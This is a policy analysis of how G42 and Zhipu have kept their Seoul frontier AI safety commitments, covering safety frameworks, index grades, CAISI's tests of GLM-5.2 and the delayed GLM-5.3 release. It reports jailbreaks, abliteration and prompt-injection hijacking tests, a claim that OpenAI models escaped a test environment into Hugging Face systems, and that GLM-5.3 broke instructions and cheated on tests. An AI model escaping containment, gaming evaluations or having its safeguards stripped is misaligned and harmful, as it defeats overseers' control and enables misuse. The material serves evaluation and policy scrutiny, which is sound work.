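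Gallagher's letter also described Song-Chun Zhu, a Chinese AI researcher formerly at the University of California, Los Angeles, as one of DarkMatter's main research collaborators. The jobs site Employbl, a weak source, lists Zhu under DMAI, a Los Angeles company working on AI for education and health. The shared name, the Guangzhou connection and Zhu's apparent role make a mix-up between the two companies look likely, though nobody seems to have confirmed it.

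If the committee did make this mistake, the five companies are not evidence of a link between G42 and Emirati spyware. The mistake would also cast doubt on the claim that DarkMatter is G42's corporate affiliate, for which the letter gives no ownership record. It would not affect the other evidence of Xiao's time at Pegasus, or Gallagher's separate listing of Pegasus's Chinese subsidiary.

Neither G42 nor the Commerce Department responded when The Washington Times (2024) asked about the letter. The following month G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and Gallagher said he was "glad", according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). The sale addressed part of his complaint about China but had no bearing on DarkMatter or ToTok.

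### What G42 and the UAE have denied

G42 responded two days after the committee released the letter. In its *Statement on the New York Times article* and the letter, the company "categorically" denied allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It said it had worked with some Chinese companies, as global technology firms commonly do, but that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies.

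The statement does not mention DarkMatter, Pegasus, ToTok or surveillance. It offers a general assurance that G42 operates within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries" and obeys all applicable laws. This does little to rule out helping the UAE government with surveillance, which could be legal in the UAE. When an Abu Dhabi newspaper asked for more, G42 said it was unable to comment further (Cabral, *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties*, 2024).

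G42 had given an equally general answer a few weeks earlier, when it responded to questions from The Wire China by saying that it developed "responsible AI solutions" and that clients and partners had responded very positively, including to its work on AI ethics and regulation. Companies often decline to discuss their executives' previous jobs, and silence is not an admission. But G42's denials, even if entirely true, do not address the surveillance claims.

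The CyberScoop and Fox Business reports on the 2021 charges include no response from the UAE government. The most detailed denial from the Emirati side is DarkMatter's answer in the Alhathloul case, which gives only the company's position.

### What has emerged since G42 signed

New information since May 2024 has mostly concerned China. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that a CIA officer in Abu Dhabi had examined G42's leadership, partnerships and security, including Xiao's role, and spent several months advising Tahnoon on what to change. G42 then removed Chinese technology from its systems. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, visited its headquarters and was satisfied, according to a summary of the investigation in Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed*. All this happened before Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024.

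This is the closest thing to an outside inspection of G42 on record, and it went in the company's favour. But its reported purpose was to stop American technology from reaching Beijing, so American officials could be satisfied without asking whether G42 had helped the UAE monitor its own residents.

Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report, repeats a press claim that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that helped improve Chinese missiles. The senators also write that Xiao "previously ran" an app that American intelligence agencies had identified as a spy tool. Their source is the 2023 newspaper article on G42, so the report adds no independent evidence about ToTok.

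The senators focus mainly on money. Weiss (2026) reported that four days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a Trump family crypto company. Xiao later joined its board, according to the senators. These ties make it harder to see later American decisions in G42's favour, including permission to buy advanced chips, as neutral judgements that the firm's past no longer matters, though they are not evidence of spying.

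The main development concerning DarkMatter is the Alhathloul lawsuit, which could uncover documents about who ran Project Raven and who received the data. It remains unproved that G42 inherited any of that work or gave the government access to ToTok users. The case may not help settle either point, because G42 is not a defendant and Alhathloul's claims concern a phone hacked in 2017, a year before G42 existed.

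## What does G42's safety framework commit it to, and has G42 followed it?

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, in time for the only deadline in the Seoul commitments. The framework is one of the more complete that signatories have published. There is much less public information about whether G42 has followed it, and G42's models may not be advanced enough for the most demanding parts to apply.

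Two non-profits, METR and SaferAI, helped G42 write its safety framework. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk. Both later published comparisons of companies' frameworks that included G42's, but neither is a fully independent judge of a framework it helped write.

### Thresholds and safeguards

G42 set thresholds for two dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the biological threshold. A model reaches that threshold if it could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, or help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. The cyber threshold, according to G42's summary, concerns models that enable automated attacks.

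The same summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions". Yet G42 said in its press release that the framework also had "clear capability thresholds" for "autonomous decision-making risks", and it repeated the claim in October 2025. METR's list of the threats each framework covers includes only biological and cyber threats for G42. This gap matters because the ministers in Seoul named AI's potential to evade human oversight as one of their two examples of severe risk.

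As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to strengthen its safeguards on two separate scales, each with four levels.

| Level | Deployment safeguards, against misuse | Security safeguards, against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | Few restrictions; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring and filtering of prompts | Access controls and simulated attacks |
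| 3 | Red-teaming and release in phases | Encryption, with access requiring more than one person |
| 4 | "Maximum safety protocols" | "Maximum security measures" |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's comparison of twelve companies, counts the security scale among the framework's strengths. It gave G42 the highest score of the twelve for stating what its security must achieve at each level of danger. At one level, for example, G42 says it should be highly unlikely that a malicious organisation, even a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model's weights. The deployment scale is weaker at the top. The paper found detailed measures for the first three levels but not for the fourth, which is meant for the most dangerous models.

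G42's promise to stop, a matter covered by paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, is fairly weak. Stelling and colleagues graded how clear and binding the promise was and gave G42 no more than 25 per cent, while the four best companies received 50. METR found that G42's framework was one of only six to contain all nine common elements it checked for, including conditions for halting both development and deployment, but it recorded only whether each element was present.

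### Who checks G42's work

G42 gave responsibility for the framework to a Frontier AI Governance Board with four members, all from inside the company: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, as the board's leader. G42 describes its dedicated management committee for AI risk in more detail than any of the other eleven companies, but it scored 10 per cent or less for oversight by its board of directors, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs.

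To compensate for this, G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance with the framework and to annual public transparency reports. It is to report detailed capability test results to its governance board and senior executives at least every six months, but it did not commit to publishing them. It also promised independent internal audits and a way for employees to report breaches anonymously.

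The plan had three phases. In the first six months, G42 would set up its governance and basic security and define dangerous capabilities. In the next six, it would expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After a year, it would move on to continuous improvement and collaboration with outside organisations.

### Surveillance and government customers

G42 set no threshold for surveillance, and its summary of the framework mentions neither surveillance nor government customers. The cyber threshold comes closest to covering surveillance. A model that could find flaws in phones, like the one Project Raven's Karma tool exploited, might well reach that threshold, but a model that helped police search seized phones would not, because it would not be attacking anything.

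In its framework, G42 promises to share "more detailed information" with the UAE government than with the public. Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 90 per cent for sharing information with governments and other companies, level with Anthropic. Sharing information with the government makes sense if the worry is that a model could help a terrorist, but it offers no protection to someone worried about the UAE government itself.

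G42 went somewhat further eight months later in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The report names law enforcement as one of several sensitive areas where G42 classifies AI systems as high-risk, following the approach of the EU's AI Act. A committee must approve sensitive uses before deployment. The report also describes new "flow-down requirements", conditions that a customer accepts along with a model and that may limit what the customer uses it for.

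These conditions partly address Peng Xiao's admission in 2023 that G42 loses control of its models once customers have them. But G42 gives a mild example, in which a customer may have to tell people when they are talking to an AI. In the report, G42 does not name any police or intelligence customers or mention Presight, its arm that sells to police forces. It also does not disclose how many sensitive uses the committee has approved or refused.

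### What SaferAI's scores measure

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of the twelve Seoul signatories that had published one. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if it did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent. G42 scored 24 per cent overall, against a median of 18, and came third behind Anthropic (34) and OpenAI (33).

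All of these scores look poor because the criteria come from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54 per cent.

The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. SaferAI published quotations and reasoning for every score so that readers could check them. The criteria are probably a bigger concern than generous marking, because they are based on a proposal that SaferAI staff published in February 2025, the same month as G42's framework. If SaferAI advised G42 to include what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, G42 would score well even if the marking was fair.

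G42's third place also depends heavily on its governance score. The table gives the top five companies' scores in per cent, and the final column averages the three dimensions other than governance.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
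| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 20 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 23 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 | 23 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 16 |

G42's four scores average about 24. Without governance, its average falls to about 20 and it drops to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 scores nearly twice the median on governance but only one to three points above the median on the other three dimensions.

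Governance is also the easiest part of a framework to write well without much technical work, because a company can copy the committees, audits and hotlines long used in banking and other industries. Working out how to tell whether a model is dangerous is harder, and here Stelling and colleagues found G42's thresholds imprecise. They also found no justification for believing that its tests would draw out as much from a model as a real attacker could, and no plan for models that might cause harm without anyone directing them to.

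Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures what companies promise, not what they do. A company that promises an annual audit gets credit for it even if no audit takes place. The researchers cite xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests). G42's score of 90 per cent for external audits therefore reflects its promises and does not show whether any audits have happened.

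### What G42 has done since

G42 kept one promise, at least for the first year, by publishing its first transparency report in October 2025, eight months after the framework. It said it would update the report every year. A second report was due in October 2026, but it is unclear whether G42 published one.

In the first report, G42 says it has set up a repository to track all the models it is developing, a checklist of more than forty questions for AI it buys from others, and an anonymous hotline run by an outside company. It also says 92 per cent of its full-time employees have completed basic training in AI risks and ethics. These are G42's own claims, but they are specific enough for an auditor to check.

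In place of the governance board, the report describes a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee", which reviews both advanced models and sensitive uses of AI. G42 may have renamed the board or expanded its role, but it does not explain the change or list the committee's members. The committee sits below an executive council whose authority comes from Xiao. In October 2025, when the framework's first phase should already have ended, G42 described this council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much.

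There is less evidence that G42 has carried out the external audits. The framework called for one every year, so the first was due by about February 2026. In the October report, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct" them, without naming an auditor or a date. In February 2026, G42's *Publications* page listed the transparency report but no audit. G42 may have met the deadline anyway, because it promised to have audits done but did not promise to publish them. But without a published result, or at least an auditor's name, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 has kept the promise for which it scored so highly.

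The most serious gap is that G42's transparency report includes no test results for biological or cyber risks, the two dangers for which G42 set thresholds. It does not identify which models G42 tested for these risks or show how close any came to the thresholds. When G42 launched the framework, it said the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The report instead describes G42's public benchmarks for medical models and Arabic text, which are useful but measure other things, such as clinical safety, factual accuracy and helpfulness.

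It is unclear whether G42 has instead published such results with individual models. In October 2025 it was still adding information on responsible AI to its model cards, which until then had covered technical details. The six-monthly internal reports may contain the missing results. A company can say that it tested a model and that the model stayed below the threshold without revealing anything dangerous, even though there are good reasons not to publish everything about a model's ability to help with weapons.

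In May 2026, G42 still offered the framework for download, with no mention of a new version.

### Is G42 a frontier developer?

The test results may be missing simply because G42 had no model worth testing for these dangers. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and Stelling and colleagues do not include G42 in their "frontier five", a group chosen for the capabilities of their models and made up of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. In the transparency report, G42 names one language model of its own, Jais, which is designed for Arabic, and does not suggest that it rivals the leaders' best models.

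If G42 has no frontier models, its own framework requires little more of it than the Seoul commitments do. G42 would have to keep evaluating its models, but a model well below the thresholds could stay at the first level of both scales, with basic safeguards and perhaps an open release. The promise to halt development would not restrict G42, because no model would come near the point at which it had to stop.

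Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility for companies outside the frontier five in general. Such companies had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The frontier five may have something to learn from them, or ambitious promises may be easier to publish for a company under less pressure to carry them out. G42 has so far made strong written promises on audits but published no audit, which fits the second explanation, though one company's record over less than two years is not much evidence.

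One reason the framework could still matter is that G42 also uses AI made by others, and paragraph IV covers deploying models as well as developing them. G42 could therefore be bound when it offers another company's frontier model to customers. Its procurement checklist suggests that it accepts some responsibility for such models, but it has not said how its biological and cyber thresholds apply to them.

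The other reason is that the commitments define frontier AI relative to the best models of the day, while G42's biological threshold is fixed. As METR notes, OpenAI reported in early 2025 that one of its systems, before safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A developer that matched that system a year or two later would no longer be at the frontier, but its model could be just as dangerous. G42's framework would then require stronger safeguards even though the Seoul definition might not cover the model.

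## Has Zhipu kept its promise, and how safe are its models?

Zhipu missed the only deadline in the Seoul commitments. It had promised a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and still had none on 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). There is no sign that it has published one since. Most of the evidence on the safety of its models comes from outsiders, who can test the models because Zhipu lets anyone download them.

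### Which signatories have published a framework?

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents. Two more had published something short of a framework, and six had published nothing.

| Headquarters | Framework | Something narrower | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
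| China | – | – | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | – | Technology Innovation Institute |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics | – |
| Canada | Cohere | – | – |
| France | – | – | Mistral AI |

IBM summarised how it already governs AI, without a framework for severe risks. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

Companies outside China also broke the promise, including Inflection AI from the United States and Mistral from France, whose summit set the deadline. Neither Zhipu nor the Technology Innovation Institute, the two signatories that the British government had singled out in May 2024, kept the promise.

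Still, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, while twelve of the other seventeen had. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before the Paris summit, which may excuse them for missing the deadline but not for publishing nothing in the ten months that followed. Zhipu had almost nine months to prepare, and being on the Entity List did not prevent it from publishing a framework. Three companies are too few to show whether being Chinese was the reason.

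Zhipu also can no longer argue that its models are too far behind the leaders to count as frontier AI. By August 2026 it was citing a test score that put GLM-5.3 level with closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

METR's list records only whether a framework exists, and some companies have since weakened theirs. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These changes weaken the original promise, though they do not necessarily breach the Seoul text.

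### How does Zhipu score in the AI Safety Index?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents and a 35-question survey sent to the nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

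The experts could decide which indicators mattered most. They also received a summary of Chinese AI regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by the Western practice of publishing voluntary policies.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | F | B- |
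| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D- | B+ |
| Overall, summer 2026 | D- | D- | F | F | C+ |
| Overall, winter 2025 | D | D- | D | – | C+ |

Zhipu came fifth of the nine, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its overall grade fell from D to D- between the two editions. But the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the drop is weak evidence that Zhipu's practices got worse.

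Zhipu got its best grade, a C-, for current harms, where grades depend heavily on how models perform in standard safety tests. Meta got a D- in the same area. Zhipu got F grades for how it looks for dangerous capabilities, governs itself and prepares for extreme risks. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, and it acknowledges that this makes poor safety work hard to distinguish from poor disclosure, so an F for risk assessment does not prove that Zhipu did no testing.

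Zhipu got a D- for safety frameworks even though it had none. The institute said the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". In effect, the experts gave Zhipu some credit for rules it has to follow anyway.

Signing the Seoul commitments does not seem to have set Zhipu apart. Alibaba, which never signed, scored 0.87 overall on a scale that runs to 4.3, while Zhipu scored 0.88. Mistral signed and came last. DeepSeek, another Chinese company that never signed, scored below Zhipu, but its grade is now out of date because it published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. That policy is close to what Zhipu promised in Seoul.

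Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The survey asked about whistleblowing, outside testing before release, companies' internal use of their own models, and safety teams. The institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. It credited the company with some safety research built into its products, some capacity to respond to incidents, and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. But it found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers. The institute could not verify the companies' answers, so Zhipu's response is better evidence of openness than of good practice.

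On existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, the institute said Zhipu's strategy was to defer entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". It criticized Alibaba and DeepSeek in identical words, which suggests a general verdict on Chinese developers more than a close reading of Zhipu's plans. No company did well in this area, and the top grade was a D+. But Zhipu agreed in Seoul to set its own thresholds, and deferring to the government falls short of that commitment.

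### What did American tests of GLM-5.2 find?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, too late for the summer Index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing the model three weeks later. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had put Zhipu on the Entity List, so it is not a neutral judge. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its methods in detail, and outsiders can repeat the public tests.

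CAISI's staff downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran them on their own servers. To check that they had set the model up correctly, they reproduced two of Zhipu's published benchmark results.

CAISI then combined the results of many tests into one score, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model a capability level θ and each task a difficulty level δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when the two levels are equal, and a higher chance the more its capability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI fitted these levels to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks.

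By this measure GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks it was level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In its own cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI soon found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks.

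The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The model had up to 300 turns on each task and never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with an attack if the request isn't overtly malicious. A model that always refused would be less useful to security researchers, who also build such attacks for legitimate reasons, but a criminal could get the same help by not stating a malicious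 purpose.

GLM-5.2 was also not among the strongest models at this work. In CAISI's separate capability tests on all 41 ExploitBench flaws, it reached 21 per cent of the possible milestones, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

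The model did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

The comparison with American models is not quite like for like, because CAISI tested those models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. It did so because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no such filters. CAISI did not test Zhipu's own online service, which may be stricter, but the downloaded version is the one that matters for the people most likely to misuse the model.

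Zhipu had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, its safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. This seems inconsistent with the public reporting it promised in Seoul.

### Why users can remove the safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen what users ask and what the model answers, watch for suspicious patterns, and close accounts. These safeguards don't come with the weights when a company releases them. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek acknowledges this problem in its new policy, under which it will test any model without its server-side protections if it intends to release that model openly.

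The refusals that a developer trains into a model come with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can alter them. A user can train the model further on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. A user can also find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it, a method called abliteration. CAISI did not try either method on GLM-5.2, so it described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

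A developer also cannot recall weights once people have copied them. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can fix its own service and publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work. A risk assessment by an open-weight developer like Zhipu therefore loses nearly all its value if it is done after release.

The same openness lets outsiders examine a company that discloses little. CAISI did not need Zhipu's permission or cooperation to test GLM-5.2. As a result, there is more public evidence about the dangerous capabilities of Zhipu's models than of G42's, even though G42 has published a framework and Zhipu has not. But outsiders can test a downloaded model only after its release, and their tests cannot show what the developer knew beforehand or who in the company approved the release.

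Zhipu defends open release on security grounds. In July 2026 its founder, Tang Jie, argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Later that month the company gave an example (IT之家, 2026, *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署、随时调用，并真正掌握在使用者手中*). During a safety evaluation, OpenAI models had broken out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help with the attack logs, but commercial closed models refused to process them because they contained real attack code and passwords. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days it might have taken.

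Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because it ran on private machines and did not refuse to handle attack code. Those features are a real advantage, but they also help attackers.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu was more cautious with its next model. It launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Zhipu explained that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than it expected. Zhipu had trained the model to find software flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as unintended.

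This time Zhipu published its cyber results. GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 77 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on the same benchmark, so Zhipu's figures look roughly reliable. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

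A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that Zhipu was, to their knowledge, the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying an open release on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) includes this remark and reports that Zhipu had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. These steps are close in substance to the testing and safeguards that Zhipu promised in Seoul, and they came after the Index had graded it F for risk assessment.

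GLM-5.3's weights went online on 28 August. IT之家 reported that the licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement does not prevent a criminal from downloading the model and misusing it.

Outside tests since then suggest that the extra work did little to prevent misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting open-weight models as dangerous. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, by Pogorelec (2026), reports that the security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3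 and recorded successful multistage attacks and, in separate tests, cases where the model broke its instructions.

How much danger this adds depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's cyber index, but was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Defenders with access to closed models therefore had a short head start. The developers of the closed models had also restricted who could use the models' strongest hacking abilities, while anyone with enough computing power could run GLM-5.3.

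Without a safety framework from Zhipu, people outside the company can't properly judge its decision to release the weights. Zhipu may have had good reasons, but it has published no threshold, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have led it to keep the weights private.

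## Did the signatures spread safety practices in China and the Gulf?

The signatures could have spread safety practices by changing what the signatories themselves did or by leading other companies to follow their example. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the signatures, so the evidence for either effect has to come from timing, wording and the reasons that companies and officials give.

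In China, promises like the Seoul ones spread within months. The Seoul text probably influenced them, but there is little sign that Zhipu's signature did. In the Gulf, G42 changed what it published, but the region's only other signatory had not done the same by late 2025.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seven months after Seoul, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The organiser was the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

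The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open with outsiders and support research on frontier safety. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared this text with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation, and some identical wording. He concluded that there were good reasons to think the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text.

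But the Seoul commitments are built around thresholds, and the Chinese commitments put much less weight on them. The promise to stop when a model is too dangerous, which would constrain a company most, therefore spread least. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy. The Chinese commitments cover data security and critical infrastructure more fully, and they include a line on safety measures for open-source projects.

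The resemblance is evidence that the Seoul text had influence, but not that Zhipu's signature did. The text was public, so CAICT could have borrowed from it even if no Chinese company had signed. In its follow-up, CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025. It cited the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples to follow, and both predate Seoul. Zhipu had no framework that CAICT could have cited.

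China has also produced domestic versions of international AI agreements without any company taking the lead. Singer notes that Beijing launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In his account, an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese origins. Zhipu may still have helped spread safety practices, for example by showing other companies that signing caused no trouble in China, but there is no direct evidence of this.

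The Chinese commitments may in time matter more than the Seoul ones, because an organisation backs them. CAICT's request for details is more follow-up than the Seoul text provides for. According to Singer, the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 also formed the basis of Chinese legal rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies updated the commitments in July 2025, and five more joined. The new version is still voluntary, but it calls for them to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

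### MiniMax and 01.AI

The case that Zhipu's example influenced others is stronger for the two Chinese companies that later joined the Seoul commitments. According to Singer, the drafters had approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. In late January 2025 he hoped that more would join in Paris, and by 7 February MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. Both start-ups compete with Zhipu, and it is plausible that they noticed their rival on the list beside OpenAI and Google.

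MiniMax and 01.AI may have signed for reasons other than Zhipu's example. Both had made similar promises in China six weeks earlier, so the Seoul text committed them to little more, and the approaching summit gave them an occasion to sign. The other fourteen companies that had endorsed the Chinese commitments in December, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign the Seoul ones. Even if Zhipu's example did lead MiniMax and 01.AI to sign, neither had published a safety framework, as the Seoul commitments require, by the end of 2025.

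MiniMax has since moved closer to the practice. In December 2026 it unveiled M4, which it said could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own systems. It restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). The article, published in the state newspaper Global Times, presents the decision as a sign of Chinese responsibility.

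That is roughly what paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments asks for. But companies that never signed took similar steps in the same few months. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed the offensive hacking skills of its Kimi model and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. Signatories and non-signatories both had models that had become good at hacking, which explains their caution better than a promise only some of them had made.

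The same doubt applies to Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026. The delay came 27 months after Zhipu signed, and Zhipu attributed it to the model's unexpected hacking ability. The commitments may have made Zhipu's staff readier to act on such a finding. Other Chinese companies may also have copied the delay. That would be a kind of norm spreading, though the companies would be following Zhipu's example rather than the commitments it signed.

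### Regulation, standards and outside advisers

Chinese companies also face rules and guidance unrelated to the Seoul commitments. These are the main ones, along with the first policy on severe risks published by a large Chinese developer.

| Measure | Date | Who issued it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | Binding |
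| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, with new versions in September 2025 and September 2026 | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Guidance |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025, since updated | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Voluntary |
| DeepSeek's risk management policy | December 2026 | DeepSeek | Company policy |

The Interim Measures came nine months before Seoul, so Zhipu's signature cannot explain them. They require companies to register public-facing models that could sway opinion and to pass a security assessment before releasing them. A Chinese developer that tests its models before deployment may simply be obeying this rule. But the assessments mostly concern content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" or discriminates against people. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 categories of risk to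 test for, also mainly about content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability. Regulation therefore explains much of Chinese safety testing, but not an interest in the risks of weapons or loss of control.

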